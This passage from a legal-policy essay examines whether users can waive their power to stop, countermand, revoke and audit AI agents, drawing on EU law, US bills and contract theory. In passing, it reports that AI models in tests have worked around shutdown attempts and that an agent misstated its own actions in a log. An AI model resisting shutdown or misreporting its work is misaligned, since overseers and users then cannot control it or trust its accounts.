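Once Joan has pressed the button, the agent's design determines how soon the work ends. In an agent service run by the German company T-Systems, text stops appearing on the screen immediately, but the work continues until the current step is finished, according to T-Systems' *Execution Management* guide. If that step is to send a batch of 500 emails, they may all go out after the text has stopped. The delay is useful because stopping in the middle of a step can leave a file half written or a payment unrecorded.

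The provider usually has a faster and more reliable way to stop the agent than the user does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off the output of the company's own AI jobs within 35 seconds of an order. The company built it for its own research, and its customers can't use it. Even this system could be too slow to stop a payment, because EU law requires banks to deliver instant euro transfers within ten seconds. In 35 seconds, an agent sending ten messages a second could also send 350 more before it was stopped.

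In tests, AI models have sometimes worked around attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to put the stop control in ordinary software outside the model.

Some things are beyond any stop button, however fast it is.

| What the agent has already done | After Joan presses stop | What might still help her |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an instant bank transfer | The recipient has the money | A refund from the recipient, or a fraud claim |
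| Paid a shop by card | The payment stands | A dispute through the card's issuer |
| Emailed 200 people | They have the email | A correction |
| Ordered a washing machine | The order stands | The shop's cancellation or returns policy |
| Asked a travel company's agent to book flights | The other agent keeps working | A separate message to the travel company |

The last case is likely to become more common as agents deal with one another. Joan has authority over her own agent but not over the travel company's. Staufer and colleagues note that even the companies that build agents have limited control over how those agents interact with outside tools. A provider could program its agent to tell everyone it was dealing with to halt, but the travel company would still decide whether to do so.

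### Proving that she stopped it

Joan may need evidence of when she halted or dismissed the agent, as Wells Fargo's customers do when they revoke an agent's authority. The most effective way to stop an agent may leave the least evidence. Yue stopped hers by running to the computer, which might leave no record she could show a bank. Her typed orders didn't stop it, but they are timestamped and together would be excellent evidence that she had told the agent to stop.

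A well-designed stop button both halts the agent and records the user's order. T-Systems' system announces each cancellation to every device connected to the conversation, and a provider could easily save that announcement as a dated receipt. Joan would have a weaker case if her only evidence were the agent's own account. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in an online shopping basket, when it had put in two. A record made by the software that received Joan's order to stop is more reliable than a model's summary of what it did next.

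The right to halt could also count against her. If the agent loses $4,000 over an afternoon and she never presses stop, the provider can argue that she could have prevented the loss but didn't. This applies Green's worry about blame to a household. The argument is reasonable if she watched the agent empty her account and did nothing. It is much weaker if the mistake was hidden, since people checking an agent's work failed to fix such mistakes in most attempts. A law that gives users the right to halt should therefore not treat every loss they failed to stop as their fault.

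### Design duties under EU law

Some laws require a stop function whatever the user has signed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Providers must also help the people overseeing these systems stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

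Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public authorities enforce these duties, so a clause in a customer's contract can't remove them.

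Joan would get little from either article. High-risk systems are mainly those used as safety components of regulated products or in eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. Buying detergent and moving savings are not on the list. Article 26 also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal purposes. If Joan's employer used an AI system to assign work based on staff behaviour, that system could well be high-risk, but the employer would choose who oversaw it and might not choose Joan.

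The oversight duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties are unchanged but now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas. Systems in regulated products have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mostly bought the EU time.

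The EU's Data Act has a narrower rule that is closer to halting an agent in mid-transaction. Article 36 covers smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, often on a blockchain. Whoever sells one must ensure that its transactions can be ended or interrupted and that the record of what it did can be archived, which is something like requiring both halting and auditing. The article applies only to smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, so it does not cover an agent that uses one to buy a washing machine. The European Commission proposed deleting the article in November 2025, so it may not last.

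Both laws put the duty on the company that builds the system, which can meet it for every user at once when designing it. A right in the user's contract can't protect all users this way. But neither law gives the user a right to press the button, so Joan would still need the non-waivable right.

### Outsiders who need the agent stopped, or need it to finish

The 5,000 strangers whom Joan's faulty agent might message cannot stop it themselves, so her right to halt it protects them only if she is awake to use it. If she stops it after the first hundred messages, she spares everyone else. But if the messages start at two in the morning, her right does not help them until she wakes up. A complaints address that reached somebody at the provider who could stop the agent would then protect them better.

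Halting can also hurt outsiders. Suppose an agent has sold Joan's two tickets for tonight's concert for $180. The buyer has paid, and the agent is about to transfer the tickets when Joan halts everything because of a suspicious washing machine order. The buyer misses the concert, though he would have had his tickets a few seconds later if she had stopped only that order. A panicked user will press the most prominent button, so providers should make the button for stopping a single action as easy to find as the one that halts everything.

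Better design can prevent some of this harm. If the agent is changing Joan's car insurance, it should buy the new policy before it cancels the old one, so that a halt between the two steps leaves her with two policies for a day rather than none. After a halt, it should list what it left unfinished. Users already face this problem when agents stop too soon without being told to. Such stops made up 4.5 per cent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit.

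But a provider could abuse the idea of a safe stop by deciding that the safe thing is always to finish the task, which would force users to wait when they have a right to halt the agent. An orderly stop is also dangerous if someone has hijacked the agent, because the hijacker may steal more with each extra step. Engineers who design industrial machinery deal with this by distinguishing between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An agent could offer both, with the orderly stop as the default and the immediate stop for emergencies.

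Stopping an agent immediately will sometimes leave an outsider worse off. Even if Joan owes the provider nothing for halting its agent, she still owes $180 to the man who bought her tickets.

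## Which rules lie between forbidding waivers and enforcing them all?

Some rules fall between banning waivers and enforcing them all. A law could let Joan stop her agent in the fourth month but still make her pay the man who bought her concert tickets. It could also let her give up the power to stop the agent, but only for a month or only after she passes a test. The table compares these rules with both extremes.

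| Rule | Protection for users | Commitment lost | Cost of running it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all waivers | High, if the stop button works | All of it | Simple for courts, but a regulator has to hunt for disguised waivers | Exit fees, rebates, missing buttons |
| The power always works, but using it may cost damages | High against large losses, low against small ones | Some, because the provider gets money and not an uninterrupted year | Courts have to calculate small sums | Contracts that set the damages too high |
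| A default that is deliberately hard to change | High for most users, low for those who change it | Little, for users who want it badly enough | High, because someone has to design and check the hurdles | Providers help users over the hurdles |
| Waiver after independent advice or a waiting period | Moderate | Little | High for advice, low for waiting | Friendly advisers; users who let the period run out |
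| Waiver for a limited time or sum | High against large losses | Long or large promises | Low | Automatic renewal; splitting one transfer into many |
| Free waiver with disclosure | Low | None | Low | Providers hardly need one |

### Making the promise harder to give

In *Regulating Opt-Out*, the law professor Ayres (2012) gives the fullest account of how the law can regulate changes to a default. Some of the conditions he discusses only make sure that people know what they are agreeing to. A law might require set wording, a statement of the user's reasons, or a lesson on what the clause does followed by a test. Joan might have to say what she could do if the agent ordered eleven washing machines. If she answers correctly and still wants the promise, she gets it, so a soft paternalist would have no objection.

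Other conditions are meant to discourage people from waiving. Ayres calls a default with such conditions sticky or "quasi-mandatory", and recommends it where harm to outsiders or to the user is a real concern but too small to justify a ban. A sticky default can work better than a ban because some people want the waiver much more than others. His numerical example also applies to AI agents. Suppose 100 users would like to waive their control powers, and each waiver costs outsiders $20. Twenty users would gain $100 each by waiving, and the other eighty would gain $5 each.

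If waiving is free, all 100 do it. They gain $2,400 and outsiders lose $2,000, for a net gain of $400. A ban produces no gain. But if waiving takes $5.01 worth of trouble, the eighty don't bother. The other twenty gain $2,000, outsiders lose $400, and the trouble costs about $100, for a net gain of about $1,500. If each waiver instead costs outsiders $25, free waivers produce a net loss of $100, while requiring the same trouble still produces a net gain of about $1,400.

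The example works only if users go to the trouble themselves, and a provider that wants waivers will try to spare them that trouble. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) links the failure of defaults to firms that oppose them and have access to the consumer, confusing choices, and people who are unsure what they want. A sign-up screen for an AI agent could easily combine all of these. The provider could draft the user's reasons for her and coach her through the test, and the agent could probably pass the test for her.

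Ayres also suggests penalizing firms that use a forbidden method of changing a default. Penalties would be useful here because a provider otherwise loses little by including a void clause in its terms. Many users will not know that the clause is void and will obey it.

British law requires independent advice before a worker settles an employment claim, but an hour with a lawyer could easily cost Joan more than the $120 her promise would save her. A waiting period is cheaper, but Ayres notes that people rarely use their right to cancel during one. Willis considers requiring consumers to spend some time under the default before they may leave it. Joan would then have to use the agent for a month at $30, with a working stop button, before signing the promise. She would learn whether the agent buys the right detergent but almost nothing about rare disasters, because a mistake with a 3 per cent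 chance of happening in a year has only about a 1 in 400 chance of happening in the first month.

### Tuesday in the fourth month

On that Tuesday, Joan's agent is about to order the $900 washing machine and will move $4,000 out of her savings on Thursday. Her options depend on which rule the legislature chose.

If the power always works but she may owe damages for using it, pressing stop prevents both transactions. If she also leaves the plan, she owes the provider its lost profit, which is $64 on the earlier figures. That is cheap if the transfer was a mistake. If she was only annoyed about a $30 overcharge on groceries, she would do better to put up with the agent.

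Under a sticky default, the promise binds her if she gave her reasons and passed the test in January, so the machine arrives and the savings move. But she may well have given up halfway through the test, in which case she has been paying $30 a month and can stop the agent at no charge.

Suppose the law allows waivers for thirty days at a time, and only for acts worth $200 or less. Joan can stop the machine and the transfer whatever she signed, but she can't stop a $60 grocery order if she renewed her waiver this month. The provider would pay her much less than $10 a month for such a limited waiver. The provider might also have the agent move the savings in twenty instalments of $200, so the limit has to cover the total as well as each act.

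### When an exit fee amounts to a waiver

A fee for stopping the agent deters Joan whenever it is more than she expects to save, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the amount she would lose. If she puts the chance at 1 in 10, stopping the agent is worth $90 for the washing machine, where she could lose $900, and $400 for the transfer, where she could lose $4,000. A $150 fee would leave her able to stop the transfer but, in practice, not the washing machine. A $500 fee would deter her from stopping either. Even a $5 fee would deter her from stopping a $40 grocery order, because at the same odds stopping it is worth only $4.

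No single sum therefore separates a fair fee from a disguised waiver, and a legal test based on the fee's purpose would work better. If Joan leaves the plan after four months and repays her $40 in discounts, she has paid what she would have paid on the $30 plan, so the promise has cost her nothing. If she has to pay $64, the extra $24 is what she pays for breaking the promise. A rule against disguised waivers could allow the $40 charge and forbid the $64 one.

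After eleven months, stopping the agent would mean repaying $110 in discounts, which is more than the $90 that stopping a doubtful washing machine purchase is worth to her. Repayment should therefore fall due only when she leaves the plan, and stopping the agent should be free. A provider could then still offer a discount for a year's subscription, but could hardly use it to keep customers from stopping the agent.

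Willis also considers forbidding firms from treating customers differently for keeping the default. That would rule out the discount itself, which was Joan's reason for signing. A fixed dollar cap would be easier to enforce than either rule, but it would suit only one size of purchase.

Some disguised waivers involve no money. A provider might take three days to restart an agent that a user has halted, leaving her bills unpaid in the meantime. A regulator would have to ask whether the delay had a technical reason.

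### Can a user sell one power and keep the others?

The powers overlap, which limits how far a law can treat them separately. A user might want her agent to move $200 into savings every Friday, whatever she says that evening. If the law lets her give up the power to cancel the transfer but not the power to halt the agent, she can still prevent the transfer by halting the agent on Friday and restarting it on Saturday. Her waiver then restrains her only to the extent that she minds going without the agent's other work for a night. If she gave up the power to halt the agent but kept the power to revoke its authority, she could dismiss it on Friday and reappoint it on Saturday.

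A restart delay that she chose in advance would bind her more firmly, but providers would then want long delays for their own reasons. If lawmakers protect halting and revoking, any waiver of countermanding will be fairly weak. That is a small loss for most users, but she would lose most of what she wanted.

### Deals the agent has already made

The law can protect a user's power to stop an agent without undoing what the agent has already done. The Restatement makes this distinction: a principal can always revoke an agent's authority, but may still be bound to outsiders who haven't heard about the revocation. The same distinction prevents the abuse in the currency deal, because a user who halts the payment still owes the dealer.

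The difficult cases are single acts with lasting effects. An agent might sign Joan up for two years of meal deliveries. If completed deals always stand, halting the agent afterwards does little to help her. Cooling-off rights help with some of these contracts. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring separate confirmation for high-risk acts, such as irreversible transfers and legally binding submissions. If every purchase needed confirmation, the agent would do little more than list things for Joan to approve. A law could require confirmation only for commitments that last more than a month or exceed a set sum. This would be less convenient, but it would let users refuse commitments that they couldn't undo by stopping the agent later.

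### Why the record needs its own rule

Unlike halting an agent, showing its records might disclose how it works. A full log could reveal the provider's instructions to the model or its method of ranking shops, which are trade secrets. It could also contain other people's messages and addresses.

Both problems are smaller if the right covers what the agent did but not how the software decided. Zhang and Xu say an adequate log records the user's authorisations and confirmations, the times of access and action, unusual outcomes and the responses of other systems. Little of that reveals how the model works. The provider could keep its ranking formula secret, but it should have to disclose that a shop paid it a commission, because Joan can't judge the order otherwise.

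A right to know why the agent acted would be harder to honour. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning are not yet available. A law requiring them would produce explanations that sound plausible but may be wrong.

Other people's information is a smaller problem in a household than in a business. Joan has already read her mother's emails, so she learns nothing new from a log that quotes them. A travel agency's log covers thousands of customers, and a clerk checking one booking shouldn't see the others. Keeping the log can also conflict with the user's own privacy. Zhang and Xu want agents to delete credentials and data once the user revokes their authority, but a user who has just dismissed an agent over a missing $4,000 needs the log even more than before. The provider could delete her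 passwords at once and keep the log.

### Delegation rights

Zhang and Xu avoid the question of waiver by making revocability part of the definition of delegation. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use her account for her. The software must act in her name and may do only what she could do herself, and the right concerns only how she uses the account. She must also be able to revoke the delegation, so an arrangement she couldn't end would fall outside the definition.

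They focus, however, on conflicts between users and platforms, such as an online marketplace that wants to keep shopping agents out. They compare three regimes. Under Platform Control, the platform may refuse any agent. Users and agent providers then put too little work into making agents useful, because the platform can later block the agents or demand a share of the gains. Under User Control, users may bring any agent they like, but the provider doesn't bear all the harm the agent causes to others. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

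In their main simulation, Platform Control lost 19.5 per cent of the best achievable benefit, User Control 17.5 per cent and Certified Delegation 9.5 per cent. Certification beat both alternatives over only about 17 per cent of the range of standards they tried. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real market. They also attach dollar figures to disputes resembling Amazon's with Perplexity and WeChat's with Doubao, but warn against reading these as estimates of what the actual disputes cost. A single variable represents both how useful and how safe the provider makes its agent, so the simulations can't separate the two.

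None of this tests a promise between Joan and her own provider. The reasoning about investment would apply there, but it would support both binding users and leaving them free to go. A user who can't leave for a year may not want to spend a weekend teaching the agent her habits, since the provider could then let the service get worse. But a provider has less reason to build anything specially for users who can leave at any time.

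### The bills of 2026

The bill that comes closest to addressing the question is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which he released as a draft in June and introduced in July. It would give users the right to bring their own agents to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was before the Senate's commerce committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

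Under the June draft, an agent must not act against its user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It must keep real-time records and show them to her on request. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific and revocable permission, and the second agent then owes her the same duties. Those duties would apply to a travel-booking agent hired by her own agent, even if the booking agent's terms forbid interruption. Nobody can waive these duties "by contract, by terms of service, or by any form of user consent".

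Auditing therefore gets firm protection, except that the agent needn't produce records the user has told it to delete. A provider might try to obtain that instruction on the sign-up screen. Halting and countermanding get indirect protection, because an agent that carries on after Joan says "stop" is acting against her directions. The outcome is less clear for the user with the savings plan, who directed her agent in January to ignore her directions on Fridays.

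A separate part of the draft, which the non-waiver clause doesn't cover, would require the FTC to make rules giving users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and requiring prompt notice to the platform. But the draft defines the agents it protects as revocable, so a provider that made its agent irrevocable might lose its right to access platforms. For most providers, losing that right would be a worse penalty than having a contract clause voided.

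Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's act binds the user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Existing law would therefore govern completed deals. The firm also expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising, which gives some of them a reason to oppose the bill regardless of their views on stop buttons. Goodman doubts that the technical standards the bill needs exist yet, including one for a switch that revokes consent. She also notes that the FTC has become less independent of the President, which matters because the bill relies on the agency to register providers.

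Another July 2026 bill, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down, but it does not address a consumer's power over her own agent.

In Europe, Busch wants lawmakers to first settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, a question the European Law Institute's model rules also address. He would then vary the rules with the agent's independence, since an agent that asks before every purchase needs less regulation than one that doesn't. He also proposes building consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use to deal with shops. If a revocation reached every shop automatically, a non-waivable right would cost much less to administer.

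### Households, florists and hotel chains

Warner's draft gives the same rights to every user of a large platform, whatever the user's size. That rule is simple, but the reasons for the rights apply more strongly to some users than to others. They apply to a florist with four employees almost as much as to a household, so there is a good case for protecting both equally. The florist may need a higher limit on what she can promise, because a single order of roses could exceed any limit that suits a household.

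A law could let a hotel chain contract away its rights to countermand, to revoke and even to see the record. The power to halt is different because its loss can harm people outside the contract. If the chain's agent starts sending wrong cancellations to 5,000 guests at midnight, somebody at the chain or the provider has to be able to stop it.

### A sample clause

A short clause could combine several of these rules:

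1. A user may at any time halt an AI agent, countermand anything it has not yet done, or revoke its authority. No agreement may remove these powers or charge the user for using them, except as paragraph 4 allows.
2. Using these powers does not cancel a contract or payment that the agent has already made with someone who had no reason to know that its authority had ended.
3. The provider must record what the agent did, when, and on what instructions. It must keep the record for a year after the service ends and show it to the user on request. It may leave out how its software works, and private information about other people that the user has no right to see.
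4. A user may agree, for up to thirty days at a time, not to countermand acts worth up to $1,000 in total. A user who leaves a discounted plan early may have to repay the discount. A business with more than 250 employees may agree to different terms if a named person can always halt the agent.

Providers would object that paragraph 1 abolishes the uninterrupted year and leaves them with a thirty-day product that few people would pay much for. Smaller providers would add that keeping a year of records for every user costs them more per customer than it costs Google. Some privacy campaigners would also dislike the records, because a year of somebody's purchases and instructions would be valuable to thieves.

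Consumer groups would probably attack paragraph 2, which leaves Joan with eleven washing machines if the agent ordered them before she noticed. They might also say that repaying $110 in the eleventh month amounts to a penalty. Shops would like paragraph 2, but it wouldn't help the joiner until there was a contract, so he would still ask for a deposit.

Paragraph 4 would let the user with the savings plan bind her Friday transfers, since five of them total $1,000, but she could still escape the commitment by halting the agent under paragraph 1. She would object that the law protects her from the provider when she was worried about herself. A hotel group with 240 employees and three lawyers would ask why it needs protection at all.
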